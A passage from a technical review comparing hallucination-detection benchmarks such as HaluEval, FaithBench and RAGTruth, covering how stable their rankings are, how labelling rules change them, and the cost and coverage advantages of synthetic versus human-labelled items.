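A benchmark with unrealistic items could still be useful for ranking systems. HaluEval allows a rough test of this, because Li and colleagues ran the same 11 models on both the generated questions and the human-labelled replies. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.62. Claude 2 came first on the generated questions and fourth on the human-labelled replies. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, was no better than guessing on the generated questions and came second on the human-labelled replies.

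The human-labelled ranking is the less trustworthy of the two. Only 19.5% of the replies contain a hallucination, so a model that always answered "no hallucination" would be right 80.5% of the time, and none of the 11 models beat that. Vicuna's accuracy was 19.5%, the same as always answering "hallucination". The ranking therefore mostly reflects how often each model answers "no hallucination".

Chen and colleagues' results allow a similar comparison for six detection methods. The methods' ranking by AUC on HaluEval had almost no correlation with their ranking on RAGTruth (−0.14) or TRIVIA+ (0.14), but the rankings on these two human-labelled benchmarks were also only weakly correlated with each other (0.37). With six methods, any of these correlations could be due to chance, and AUC puts methods that give only a yes or no at a disadvantage. The results therefore don't show that benchmarks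 of natural errors share a ranking that HaluEval gets wrong.

Rankings of the answering models seem to be more stable. The ten models in FaithBench rank in nearly the same order under its human labels as on the leaderboard that supplied its summaries, which uses an automatic detector (a correlation of 0.90, counting only unwanted hallucinations). Yet the best detector that Bao and colleagues tested on FaithBench had a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on hallucinated and sound summaries) of only 58%. A detector that is unreliable on hard cases can apparently still rank models well across a leaderboard.

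The way FaithBench's items were selected partly explains the low accuracy. When five detectors split three to two, either two or three of them are right, so their average accuracy on such items must be between 40% and 60%. GPT-4-Turbo had no part in the selection but still scored 58%, so the items also seem to be hard in themselves.

The labelling rule can change a model's rank as much as the choice of benchmark can. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks fourth on FaithBench if only unwanted hallucinations count, but joint seventh if benign and questionable ones count too. It drops because it often added acceptable details that weren't in the passage.

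### Where synthetic items have the advantage

Synthetic items are most useful when real errors are rare. The HalluPeer experts read 58 reviews for every hallucination they found. Errors also become rarer as models improve, so people spend more of their time confirming that answers are sound. On RAGTruth's question-answering task, Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 510 of 989 answers and GPT-4 in only 48. With two annotators per answer, finding one hallucinated answer took about four human judgements for Llama and 41 for GPT-4.

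Planting errors also lets a benchmark's builder choose how many of each type to include. HalluPeer's planted errors cover nine broad types, so its team could show that wrong numbers were much easier for detectors to classify than exaggerations. The 20 real errors would have provided about two examples per type. Belikova and Rykov also credit synthetic benchmarks with targeted coverage and balanced classes, but warn that results on them may not carry over to natural errors.

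Planted errors also have exact boundaries, whereas people often mark different words for the same error. Belikova and Rykov examined 154 English answers from Mu-SHROOM, each marked by about 11 people, and compared each annotator's marks with those of the majority of the others. The F1 was 0.65 when they scored the characters marked, but 0.29 when spans had to have identical boundaries to match.

Synthetic items are also cheaper, probably by a wider margin than in the published figures. Niu and colleagues had two people label each of the 5,934 answers in RAGTruth's question-answering part. Rykov and colleagues estimated the cost of that work at $3,000, which at $25 an hour would pay for only 36 seconds per judgement. At a more realistic two minutes, the labelling would cost nearly $10,000, or $1.67 per answer. Labelling enough GPT-4 answers to find one hallucinated answer would cost about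 $34.

Automatic construction still needs some human labelling, but the amount doesn't have to grow with the benchmark. At the same pay and pace, two people could check a random sample of 300 generated items for about $500, whether the benchmark had 3,000 items or 60,000.

Some benchmarks use both planted errors and errors that language models make themselves. *OptArgus* plants single errors in 484 correct optimisation models to test whether a detector can locate each one. It then tests whether detection still works on the mixture of mistakes in language models' own attempts at the same problems.
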